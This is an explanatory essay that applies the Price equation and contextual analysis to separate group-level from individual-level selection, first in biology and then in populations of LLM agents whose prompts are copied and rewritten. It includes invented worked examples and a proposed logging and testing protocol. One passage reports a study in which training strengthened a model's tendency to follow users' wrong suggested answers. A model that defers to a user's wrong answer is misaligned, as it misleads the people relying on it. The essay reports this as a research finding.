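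The natural selection gradient, β_N, is the slope on the individual's own trait, and the social selection gradient, β_S, is the slope on its partners' average trait, N. If an individual's partners are the other members of its group, this regression is the neighbour approach with relative fitness.

If all n members of a group interact equally and both regressions use the same trait and scale, the group effect in contextual analysis is n/(n − 1) times the social gradient. The group effect is therefore twice the social gradient in pairs, but only about 1% larger in groups of 100.

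As in the neighbour approach, a social gradient contributes to selection on the trait only if partners' traits covary. The gradient describes only selection within a generation, because Wolf and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about genetics. Contextual analysis also leaves out inheritance.

We can add inheritance by applying the simple Price equation to total breeding values. The change in their average is Cov(w/w̄, A_T). Substituting the contextual regression, with c1 and c2 now on the relative scale, gives

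Δx̄ = c1Cov(x, A_T) + c2Cov(X, A_T)

if the residual is unrelated to A_T. The earlier formula for selection, c1Var(x) + c2Var(X), had variances in place of these covariances. In the population of eight the two formulas agree, because offspring match their parents and nobody affects anyone else's trait.

They can differ greatly when individuals do affect each other's traits. In cages of unrelated quail, the adjusted estimates give variances of 165 for individual weight and 32 for the cage average, and covariances with A_T of 6.6 and 13.9 respectively. Only 4% of selection on individual weight would therefore reach the next generation, compared with 43% of selection on cage averages. A biologist who compared only the gradients could conclude that individual selection mattered more, even though most of the evolutionary change would come from selection on groups.

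The same reasoning applies to the Price partition. *Trait heritability in major transitions* quotes a version by David Queller in which the between-group and within-group terms each have their own heritability. Goodnight argues that altruism can evolve even when selection against it within groups is stronger than selection for it between groups, if heritability is high enough at the group level relative to the individual level. To check this in a wild population, researchers would need a pedigree as well as the selection gradients. For software agents, the equivalent of a pedigree would be a record of what each agent copied and from whom.

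## Fitness, inheritance and membership in logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task, such as searching, running code or messaging another agent. People who run many agents in teams can copy the instructions of successful agents into new ones. If the copies vary and some spread faster than others, the population evolves, and we can ask whether selection acts on the agents or on their teams.

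Answering that requires a pedigree, which should be easier to get for software than for sea rockets. *Phylotrack* (2024), which describes tools for tracking ancestry, reports that researchers can record every parent-child link in a digital population perfectly, though they have mostly built the tracking separately for each system. Applying the two methods to working agents is still an extrapolation. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes a multilevel Price equation for firms that use AI agents, but lists how to measure some of its terms in real organisations as an open question. The agent teams in the examples below are invented, and any recommendation without a named source is inferred from the biology, not established practice.

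### The precedent of GARD

A log needs only four things for us to measure selection with the Price equation. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level*, which uses a simulation called GARD, lists them as an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of every member of both, and a link from each descendant to one ancestor. To separate selection on individuals from selection on groups, by either the Price partition or contextual analysis, we also need to know which group each ancestor belonged to during the period its fitness covers.

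GARD's groups are assemblies of up to 100 molecules. A full assembly splits in half, and the simulation removes another assembly at random to keep the number of assemblies constant. The researchers chose a version of the model in which each newcomer is drawn in by one molecule, its only parent. At each split they saved every molecule's type and the index of its parent. The order of these records also identified each molecule's assembly. A molecule still present from the previous split counted as its own parent. From these records they could count descendants and calculate the between-assembly, within-assembly and transmission terms.

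In the simulation, a molecule had a trait value of 1 if its type belonged to the core of a composition that kept recurring. A trait that researchers pick because it became common is likely to show positive selection at some level. Researchers studying agents could avoid this problem by choosing the trait using one part of the log and measuring selection in another.

The researchers concluded that cooperation between molecules led to group selection, though they studied only one random set of interactions and did not generalise from it. The apparent group selection may also be a by-product of differences between individual molecules. In their simplified rule, the rate at which a molecule recruits depends on its own type and the newcomer's type, not on its neighbours. Assemblies would then grow faster merely because they contained better recruiters, just as a group can grow faster because its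 members have good eyesight. A contextual regression on the same records could test this.

### Which unit is copied

A suitable unit is one that can be copied, so that later units resemble it. A running instance (one session of an agent) often doesn't qualify, because a program launches it from stored files and it leaves nothing behind when it ends. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, is a better candidate. So is a memory file, where an agent keeps notes between sessions. A configuration is a larger unit that combines a choice of language model with a prompt, a memory and a set of tools.

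Researchers who run experiments can decide in advance what is inherited. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), agents differ only in their system prompts, and a new agent inherits only the prompt. In the cultural evolution model in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users copy a more successful user's choice of model and its attitude (selfish or collective), but not the program that the model wrote to play the game.

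This difference affects the transmission term. Suppose a program cooperates in 90% of rounds, while programs from the same model and attitude average 60%. Imitators would get programs that average 60%, so the copying error is −0.3 if the trait is the program's rate of cooperation and zero if the trait is the attitude.

Whether there is selection can also depend on the choice of unit. Suppose one prompt tells agents to share their results and runs in six instances, while another lacks this instruction and runs in two. A week later, the sharing prompt runs in nine instances. The other prompt has given rise to two new versions that also lack the instruction, and all three run in one instance each. The proportion of instances that share is still three quarters (6/8 and 9/12), so there is no selection among instances. But the proportion of prompts with the instruction has fallen from one half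 to one quarter. Both figures are correct, since the first describes what the agents are doing and the second describes the variety of instructions available for later copying.

If the parts of a configuration spread separately, for instance because agents with different prompts exchange memory files, each part needs its own pedigree, just as an animal and its microbes need separate ones.

### What counts as success

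Harré suggests measuring an AI system's fitness by how often people use it, how much computing power it receives, how often developers update it and how many users adopt it. He separates these from measures of performance, such as accuracy, because a system can perform well without spreading. Update frequency seems a doubtful measure of fitness, since an update may replace the trait whose spread we want to explain.

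The other counts can lead to different conclusions about the same agents. The usual population of eight has three sharers in team A and one in team B. Copies follow the altruism rule, w = 2 − x + 5X. Calls go mostly to sharers, and users sign up for whole teams. The operator keeps two agents from each team, choosing sharers first, so one non-sharer stays in B. The table gives the average for each kind of agent and the two Price terms divided by mean fitness.

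| Fitness count | Sharers in A | Non-sharer in A | Sharer in B | Non-sharers in B | Between teams | Within teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies made | 4.75 | 5.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.063 | −0.047 |
| Calls received (hundreds) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Users gained | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Survival | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |

Sharing appears to reduce an agent's fitness within teams if we count copies, increase it if we count calls or survival, and have no effect if we count users. The arithmetic is valid in every row, since the Price equation does not require biological offspring. With calls as the second collection, sharers make up half of the agents but handle two thirds of the work. This larger share of the work makes sharing more common among future agents only if busy agents are also copied more, which researchers should check before they treat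 calls as fitness.

It makes sense to count both copies and survival in an agent's fitness, because both affect which agents exist later. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* (Duthie and Luque, 2025) defines fitness as births minus deaths plus one, where deaths include those of the individual and its descendants. An agent that makes three copies, loses one of them and is still running has a fitness of 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* uses a similar method. It gives each simulated agent an identifier at the start of an interval and counts its descendants at the end. These include the agent itself, if it survives, and others that have imitated it.

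An agent that imitates another by overwriting its own prompt with a copy of the other's should count as the other agent's descendant, not its own. Counting it as both would make the total number of descendants exceed the number of agents.

Duthie and Luque's definition is exact only for a closed population, but people constantly write new agents from scratch. Mann shows that these newcomers fall entirely into the transmission term, because they have no ancestor in the first population. A large transmission term may therefore reflect immigration rather than faulty copying, so the log should mark newcomers. Copies that leave the operator's system are harder to follow. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) suggests that lineage tracking could extend to things that replicate outside simulations, such as computer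 viruses.

For teams that include people, Harré divides the change in average performance into selection between groups, selection among the people in each group, selection among its AI agents, and two cross terms that relate the fitness of one kind to the performance of the other. These terms do not always add up to the total change. Suppose the only group has one person with a performance of 1 and one agent with a performance of 0. If the person's way of working ends up with three copies and the agent's with one, average performance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But every term in Harré's equation is zero, because there is only one group and neither member differs from the average of its kind. The three-level Price equation avoids this problem if we treat people and agents as subgroups of a team, because it includes selection between subgroups.

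### Prompts that change as they spread

Language models can rewrite prompts as they copy them, and may make some changes more often than others. Suppose the eight agents leave copies under the altruism rule, and the rewriting model adds the instruction to share to one in five copies of non-sharers' prompts. Of the 32 copies, 16.5 come from sharers and 15.5 from non-sharers, and 3.1 of the non-sharers' copies gain the instruction. The proportion of sharers rises from 0.5 to 0.6125. Selection accounts for 0.016 of this rise and rewriting for 0.097, so attributing the whole rise to selection would overestimate selection's effect about sevenfold.

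Pilgrim and colleagues ran a condition without selection to check whether rewriting itself introduces a bias. Each round they removed two of 20 agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. Because parents were chosen at random, the selection term is zero on average, so any consistent trend must come from rewriting. The agents' accuracy at arithmetic rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The change was not statistically significant across ten runs, but a bias of that size would matter if it were real.

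This baseline only approximates the transmission term for a population under selection. Rewriting matters only when agents are copied, and one of the experiment's markets replaced an average of just 0.74 agents per round, so the random condition probably exaggerates the bias there. Selection also changes which prompts the model rewrites. A more direct method is to have the model rewrite each parent's prompt many times outside the population and measure the trait in the results.

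The same method helps with agents that leave no copies. For a causal comparison, biologists have to estimate what the offspring of childless organisms would have been like. If the log contains the prompt of an agent that left no copies, researchers can make the missing copies. They should use the same rewriting model and instructions as the original system, and include any team messages the model would have received, because these may affect what it writes.

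### Advice from several agents

A new agent may learn from several others, but the standard Price equation links each descendant to exactly one ancestor. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) replaces this single link with weighted links. An agent's fitness is then based on the sum of its influence on others, and an agent can both influence others and be influenced by them.

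The weights given to advisers affect how much of the change counts as selection. Suppose two sharers and two non-sharers advise two new agents and are then replaced by them. Each newcomer gets advice from one sharer and one non-sharer. Both newcomers become sharers, so the proportion of sharers rises from 0.5 to 1. If we give both advisers equal weight, all four have the same fitness, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is 0.5. If we give the sharers all the weight, the selection term is 0.5 and the transmission term is zero.

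Borgstede admits that influence is often hard to measure. With AI agents, researchers could regenerate each newcomer without one adviser's message and see how much its trait changes. They would need to repeat this several times, because language models usually produce different text on each run. If two pieces of advice work only in combination, removing them one at a time will not give a unique set of weights.

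### Traits that are categories

Many of an agent's traits are categorical. For instance, its prompt might tell it to respond to a failure by retrying, asking a teammate or reporting it. Averaging these options after numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would give a result that depends on their arbitrary order.

Mann's categorical Price equation gives each unit a list with a 1 for its own category and a 0 for every other. The average of these lists is the proportion of the population in each category. If p is a unit's share of the population and z is its list, and primes mark the values for its descendants, then

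change in proportions = Σ(p′ − p)z + Σp′(z′ − z)

where Σ means adding over all the original units. The first sum is selection and the second is transmission. Mann also divides the selection part into terms between and within groups.

Suppose team A has two agents that retry and two that ask, and team B has two that ask and two that report. In A, each agent that retries leaves four copies and each that asks leaves two. In B, every agent leaves one copy. The rewriting model also changes a quarter of the retrying agents' copies so that they report instead.

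| Response to failure | Before | Between teams | Within teams | Transmission | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| Ask | 0.50 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Report | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.125 | 0.25 |

Reporting ends up as common as before only because rewriting replaced what selection between teams removed. The changes in each column add up to zero, since one category can gain only what others lose.

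As Mann concedes, this is equivalent to running an ordinary Price equation for each category with a trait of 0 or 1. The vector form is tidier but adds no information about these agents. Mann leaves two questions open that matter here: how to treat categories inherited from several parents, and how to include the effects of neighbours on fitness. Contextual analysis can address the second, using a 0-or-1 variable and a team proportion for every category except one, which is omitted because the proportions always add up to one.

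### Which team earned the copies

Teams of agents may last for only one task. In Willis and colleagues' model, agents play in random groups of 4 or 64, and each takes part in four games before users compare results. Willis and colleagues explain that multilevel selection acts on chance differences in group composition, which would average out if each agent played more games. If an agent joins four random teams instead of one, the variance in the average make-up of its teammates falls to a quarter, which makes a group effect on total fitness harder to detect. However, Hamilton showed that random grouping does not by itself favour strong altruism.

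A log can preserve more of the signal by recording results separately for each stay in a team. If an agent spends most of the week in team A but earns most of its copies through team B's help, its time in each team is a poor guide to where its fitness came from. Membership at the moment of copying may also be misleading, for example if an operator moves agents to new teams on Thursday and uses the week's results to decide which to copy on Friday. In the earlier altruism example, putting a quarter of the members in the wrong group completely hid the cost of altruism.

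Mann's between-and-within division requires each unit to belong to exactly one group, so an agent in several teams doesn't fit it, even with separate records. If the copies an agent earns in one team do not depend on what happens in another, one can analyse each stay in a team as a separate unit. If they do, a regression that includes the make-up of all the agent's current teams is a better choice.

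Mann also requires a unit's descendants to belong to the group descended from its own. When agents are copied between teams, meeting this requirement depends on which team the analysis assigns the copies to. Under the altruism rule, A's agents leave 20 copies and B's leave 12. If four of A's copies go to work in B, both teams end up with 16 agents. Measuring fitness by team size would then show no selection between teams, although the between-group term is 0.25. All 20 copies count toward A's fitness for the interval in which they were made, and the four that moved count as members of B from the next interval on.

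Shared tools can connect separate teams. Willis and colleagues describe assistants that share an online service with limited capacity, so that heavy use by some slows it down for everyone. If team A's agents overload the service, team B's agents are slowed too, so some of the effects that agents have on each other cross team boundaries. Conversely, a tool that only one team can use may raise that team's output whatever its agents are like, as rich soil does for plants.

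The trait should not depend on the team either. An agent may appear helpful only because its teammates keep asking for help. Willis and colleagues avoided this by testing each program on 5,461 possible histories of a game instead of judging it by its behaviour in one group. Nobody could test an ordinary agent so completely, but giving every agent the same set of tasks to do alone would serve the same purpose.

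### Teams of clones and quotas of copies

Operators often fill a team with copies of a single configuration. Contextual analysis can then estimate only the sum of the individual and group effects, as with clonal animals.

To learn how an inherited instruction would fare, researchers need teams whose members have different prompts. Two agents with the same prompt may still act differently, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If researchers use the observed behaviour as the trait, these differences will let the regression produce separate estimates of the individual and group effects. But copies do not inherit the differences, so the individual effect is weak evidence of how an inherited instruction would fare.

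Suppose instead that the operator allows every team the same number of new copies. This is soft selection, and the two methods disagree about it. Biologists usually have to guess whether such a limit exists, but for software it may be written in the code that assigns copies, which would make it much easier to establish.

If a team has a budget for computing power instead of a quota of copies, its output can again depend on the trait. When sharers use less computing power, a team with more of them can run more agents on the same budget. A limit on the whole population, such as the 20 places in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, would produce hard selection if the agents worked in teams and all competed for the same places.

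### Required log fields

Both methods need at least a unit, its trait, its parent and its team. The longer list below also covers the problems of rewriting, changing teams and hidden causes.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | Distinguishes a copy from its original |
| Start and end times | Establish which units existed at the start and end of an interval |
| Identifiers of all parents, with weights | Give each unit's fitness and ancestry |
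| Full prompt, memory, model version and tools at creation | Allow researchers to measure other traits later and to make missing copies |
| Trait value, measured outside the team | Keeps the trait separate from teammates' influence |
| Start and end of each team membership | Gives the team's make-up at any time |
| Copies, calls and users, by team | Allow researchers to compare different fitness counts |
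| Reason for each copy and deletion | Reveals quotas, random choices and operators' decisions |
| Shared tools, budgets and machines | Help to detect links between teams and hidden causes |

ALife Data Standards' *Phylogeny Standard*, written for artificial life research, already provides a format for the ancestry fields. It requires an identifier and a list of ancestors for every entry, and has optional fields for when the entry began and ended. The list can contain one ancestor or several, as phyloframe's *Concepts and Data Structures (Legacy)* explains. These are the closest ancestors in the file, which may not be direct parents, so if intermediate prompts are missing, several rounds of rewriting will look like one.

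Deleting old records to save space can do more damage. Phylotrack can prune family trees, which is useful for studying surviving lineages. But if pruning removes the lineages that died out, the Price equation calculation omits the units with zero fitness. Suppose three of four carriers leave four copies each and one leaves none, while four non-carriers leave two each, and all the copies are perfect. The carriers' share rises from 4/8 to 12/20, or by 0.1. If the record of the carrier that left no copies is deleted, the starting share appears to be 3/7 and the rise about 0.17.

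## Testing for group-level selection in populations of AI agents

Researchers have run populations of language-model agents in which successful agents leave copies, but most of these populations had no groups. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have divided selection among language-model agents into between-group and within-group parts, even where the agents played in groups. The existing experiments do supply several of the parts that a test for group-level selection would need.

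### Selection in a single population

In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, 20 agents each answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they were not fined for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose system prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The table gives averages over ten runs per condition.

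| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Founders with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral (random copying) | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the first market, but it also rose by 29 points without selection, so biased rewriting may explain up to half of the gain. The evidence for selection is clearer in the second market, where accuracy fell even though rewriting seemed to raise it. Accuracy fell there because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes, not because anything in the market penalised accuracy.

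Pilgrim and colleagues describe this as an optimisation process that "operates above the level of the individual agent", meaning that the population adapted although no agent learned anything or knew the payment rule. This is not group selection, although the description is easy to mistake for it. Each run had one population, which competed with no other, so the between-group term would be zero by definition.

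The last column shows a problem with small populations. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Any quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread to its descendants, whether or not the quirk saved tokens.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 12 agents played a game where one player gives up some of a resource and another receives twice that amount. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, donations tended to rise among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fall among those based on GPT-4o, with no clear trend for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

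Vallinder and Hughes also compared the generosity of survivors and non-survivors in the best run of each model. When exactly half of a population survives, the selection differential is half of that difference, so they came close to measuring the covariance term of the simple Price equation. Survivors were more generous than non-survivors in six generations of the Claude run but in only two of the GPT-4o run. But the study had no neutral condition, so a bias in how new agents write strategies could have caused some of the trends.

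The agents could also have adapted on purpose. According to the longer version of the paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), they read in their prompt that the best-performing half would survive. A neutral run should keep that sentence in the prompt, because it may affect how agents behave.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the Price equation to the training of a language model rather than to copies of agents. Their population consists of prompts paired with possible responses, and a pair's fitness is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. They rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic, but sometimes included a user's suggested answer in the question. The covariance term closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

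That analysis has only one level. Grouping the responses by prompt would not reveal selection between groups, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. Every group would therefore have a mean fitness of 1, as under soft selection.

### Random groups of four and sixty-four

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who play in random groups and tend to copy the model and attitude of users who earn more. The table shows the average share of users with the collective attitude at the end, and total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

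| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the high figures for the public goods and shared resource games in groups of four to group selection, but did not divide selection between levels. We can do this for one round of the public goods game. A contributor gives up one unit, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally, so a player's payoff is 1 − x + 2X. This is the contextual analysis equation with c1 = −1 and c2 = 2.

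In random groups of n, the variance of the group means averages 1/n of the total variance. If players always contributed or never did, and payoffs counted as fitness, the between-group term in groups of four would be +0.25 times the trait's variance, and the within-group term −0.75 times it. In groups of 64, they would be +0.016 and −0.984 times the variance. Smaller groups therefore strengthen selection between groups, as Willis and colleagues suppose, but in this case not by enough to favour contributors. The programs in the simulations also respond to what others did in earlier rounds, which can make cooperation advantageous. Measuring how much each level contributed would require calculating the terms from the simulation's records.

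The results also look less favourable to the collective attitude when compared with a neutral baseline. Random mutation switches users between the two attitudes equally often in both directions, so without selection about half the users would be collective on average. The 40% in the public goods game is below this, which suggests that selection as a whole worked against the collective attitude even in groups of four. The share of collective users ended above one half only in the shared resource game.

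Little changed when Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per comparison from 4 to 16, although group selection should have weakened if it depended on lucky groupings. This isn't strong evidence against group selection, because the average difference in payoff between the two attitudes doesn't depend on how many games each user plays, and that average matters much more than luck at the weak strength of imitation they used.

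*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case in which group structure changes the direction of selection. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. Suppose this probability is 0.9. If all six players contribute 20, each keeps 20. If one of them contributes only 18, the group misses its target, and the expected payoff is 2.2 for that player and 2 for each of the others. The player who contributed less does better than the rest of its group but far worse than anyone in the successful group.

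The researchers measured payoffs in games between five commercial models and calculated which model would prevail if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, the model that contributed least prevailed. In a population of 30 randomly divided into groups, a model that contributed exactly its fair share prevailed when the risk was moderate or high.

The Price equation helps to explain the difference. A population of six is a single table, so the between-group term is zero, leaving only the advantage of contributing less than one's tablemates. A population of 30 has several tables, so successful tables can outdo failed ones. But population size also affects how easily a rare type takes over by chance, so the comparison does not isolate selection between tables. Huynh and colleagues also cite a study in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but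 stayed prosocial under group selection.

### Collective behaviour without selection among collectives

Groups of agents can behave in ways their members would not alone, even if nobody copies any agent or group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, showed this with a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large populations, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

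Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For one pair of words, agents based on Llama 3.1 individually preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Group size also affected how predictable the outcome was. For another pair, populations based on GPT-4o settled on the same word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

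These are collective effects on behaviour, but they involve no selection among collectives. Every agent is still there at the end and has left no copies, so each counts as its own only descendant and has a fitness of 1. Both selection terms of the multilevel Price equation are then zero, and the whole change is in the transmission term. We could instead treat the words as the units that spread, since agents pick them up from each other. Some of the change would then count as selection among words, but still within a single population. Selection among collectives would require something like an operator who runs many populations and copies the ones that agree fastest.

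### Existing multilevel equations and simulations

Harré proposes a multilevel equation for organisations that use AI agents but does not calculate it from an organisation's records. Its terms need not add up to the total change, and it gives every group the same weight, which is wrong when groups differ in size. The cross terms between people and agents require a record of who works with which agent, because these covariances are always zero if we average over every possible pairing in a group.

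*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* calculates the two Price terms, but for simple simulated agents that follow fixed rules and use no language model. In the local version of the model, selection within groups usually opposed the restraint that selection between groups favoured. When everyone harvested from one global supply, the between-group term was negative in 71% of intervals and the within-group term in 78%, and every population collapsed.

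The simulation did not include a contextual regression, but the opposite signs in the local version show that the positive between-group term was not a by-product of individual selection. Such a by-product always has the same sign as the within-group term, which was negative because restraint was a disadvantage within groups. The same reasoning would apply to a log of AI agents, but it does not rule out hidden differences between groups, such as better surroundings or better tools.

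The researchers also left out the transmission term because they were interested only in the relative strength of selection at the two levels. An explanation of why a trait became more common among AI agents must include that term.

### An invented log

Suppose an operator runs 400 agents in 100 teams of four. Half of the teams have three agents prompted to share results, and the other half have one, so the variances are the same as in the population of eight. After a week, the operator replaces all the agents with 400 copies, so mean fitness is 1. On average, an agent leaves w = 0.2 − 0.4x + 2X copies.

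| | Agents | Copies per agent | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers in teams with three sharers | 150 | 1.3 | 195 |
| Non-sharers in teams with three sharers | 50 | 1.7 | 85 |
| Sharers in teams with one sharer | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Non-sharers in teams with one sharer | 150 | 0.7 | 105 |

Sharers account for 210 of the 400 copies, so selection raises their share from 0.5 to 0.525. The two methods divide this rise of 0.025 as follows:

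| | Group | Individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | +0.1 between teams | −0.075 within teams | +0.025 |
| Contextual analysis | +0.125 | −0.1 | +0.025 |

Now suppose the model that rewrites the prompts adds the instruction to share to 12 of the 190 copies made from non-sharers. Sharers then make up 222 of the 400 new agents, or 55.5%. The transmission term is 12/400 = 0.03, which is larger than the net effect of selection.

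Selection between teams is still the largest single term. Rewriting contributes more to the rise than net selection does only because selection within teams cancels most of the selection between teams.

### A test in six steps

A log like this has several possible explanations. Sharing may help teammates, or sharers may happen to work in teams with better tools. The checks below start with the easier ones. Like the invented log, this order is a proposal based on the biology and the experiments above, not an established protocol.

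1. Run the population without selection. The operator makes the same number of copies with the same rewriting model, but chooses the parents at random. In the example, sharing should still rise by about 0.03 per week on average. The neutral run also shows how much the population changes by chance. If each of the 400 copies comes from a randomly chosen agent, the sharers' proportion will typically move by about 0.025 in a week, as much as selection moved it in the log.

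2. Assign agents to teams at random, without moving tools, budgets or tasks along with them. This breaks any link between sharing and good equipment. Random teams of four have the same expected variance between teams as the original ones, so if sharing really helps teammates, both Price terms should stay about the same. If better tools were responsible, the between-team term should fall from +0.1 to −0.025, because only the sharers' own disadvantage would remain.

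3. Calculate both divisions for the original and the reassigned teams. A positive between-team term with no group effect in the contextual regression would indicate a by-product of individual selection. A group effect with no difference in output between teams would suggest a quota.

4. Repeat the calculations with other groupings, such as agents that use the same server or those that actually exchange messages. If the server predicts an agent's copies better than its team does, the team may not be the group that matters.

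5. Block the pathway through which the team is supposed to act. Here that pathway is the messages in which agents share results. Simply deleting them could change how agents behave, just as confining female water striders could. A better intervention is to deliver each team's messages to another team chosen at random. Agents then receive the same kind and number of messages overall, but the help they get no longer depends on how many sharers are in their own team.

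6. Repeat everything in independent populations. Agents in one population share ancestors, so even thousands of them may amount to a single piece of evidence about a trait. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run, not each agent, as one observation.

The two explanations predict opposite results for the second and fifth steps. The table gives the expected between-team term; the within-team term is −0.075 throughout.

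| | Sharing helps teammates | Sharers' teams have better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Agents reassigned at random | +0.1 | −0.025 |
| Messages swapped between teams | −0.025 | +0.1 |

Replication matters more for detecting the sum of the two terms than for detecting each term separately. If copies vary by chance as in the neutral run, the standard error in one week is about 0.0125 for the between-team term and about 0.022 for the within-team term, so both terms would be clearly distinguishable from noise. The net change due to selection is only as large as its standard error, 0.025. Averaging ten populations reduces that error to 0.008, which is enough to detect the net change.

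### What would refute the claim

The most direct refutation of the claim that sharing spreads because selection favours teams with more sharers would be a precisely estimated group effect close to zero after random reassignment. In the example, the standard error of the group effect would be about 0.23 with one week's log and about 0.07 with ten populations. An estimate of 0.05 from ten populations would refute the claim, because the true effect would be very unlikely to be near 2. A similar estimate from five teams would provide very little evidence either way.

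A weaker group effect could refute only part of the claim. Sharers' own disadvantage contributes −0.1 to the change in their proportion, so the group effect must exceed 0.1/0.0625 = 1.6 for selection to favour sharing overall. If the effect were 1, teams with more sharers would still leave more copies, but not enough for selection to make sharing spread. Any rise in sharing would have to come from rewriting or chance.

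Group selection can occur even when the transmission term is large, as in the invented log. It can also occur when sharing falls, because biased rewriting or selection within teams may outweigh selection between teams. These results would refute only the stronger claim that group selection explains the trend.

Under a quota, whether the claim holds depends on the definition of group selection. Before running the test, researchers should therefore decide whether they want to know if some teams outproduce others or if team membership affects an agent's success.

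### Designed and emergent selection

A positive result could also come entirely from group selection that someone programmed. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes evolutionary algorithms in which engineers deliberately divide a population into groups, an approach modeled on biological group selection. An operator who ranks teams every week and copies the best ones also imposes group selection. If the top-ranked teams have more sharers, the between-team term will be positive, but this only confirms that the operator's rule works as written.

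Selection between teams can arise without anyone designing it. For example, thousands of users might each copy whichever agent served them best, without considering its team. Agents in teams with many sharers may serve users better because their teammates help them, so users may copy them more often. No single person can stop this process by changing a rule.

The experiments fall between these extremes. Pilgrim and colleagues let bankruptcies determine which agents disappeared. They contrast this with methods that specify a fitness function, but they wrote the market's rules and decided that new agents would copy the five most profitable. They concede that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Vallinder and Hughes simply ranked agents and kept the top half.

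Designed selection can have unintended results, such as the collapse in accuracy when agents paid for tokens. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with built-in selection between groups. Agents could take in new resources or redistribute existing ones among themselves. Redistribution became more common over the generations, although selection between groups did not directly optimise for it. An unwanted trait is therefore not evidence that the designer has lost control of selection.

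The Price equation and contextual analysis give the same figures whether selection is designed or emergent, but the pattern of copying provides some evidence of which it is. If an operator copied only whole teams, all members of a team would leave the same number of copies and the within-team term would be zero. In the invented log the term is −0.075, so the operator cannot have been copying only whole teams.

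A record of why each agent was copied is better evidence, and an experiment is better still. The operator could stop using team results and choose which agents to copy by their individual results alone. If the between-team term then disappeared, the operator's rule had produced it. If the term remained but disappeared when messages were swapped between teams, help from teammates would be affecting which agents get copied, even though no one was selecting teams.
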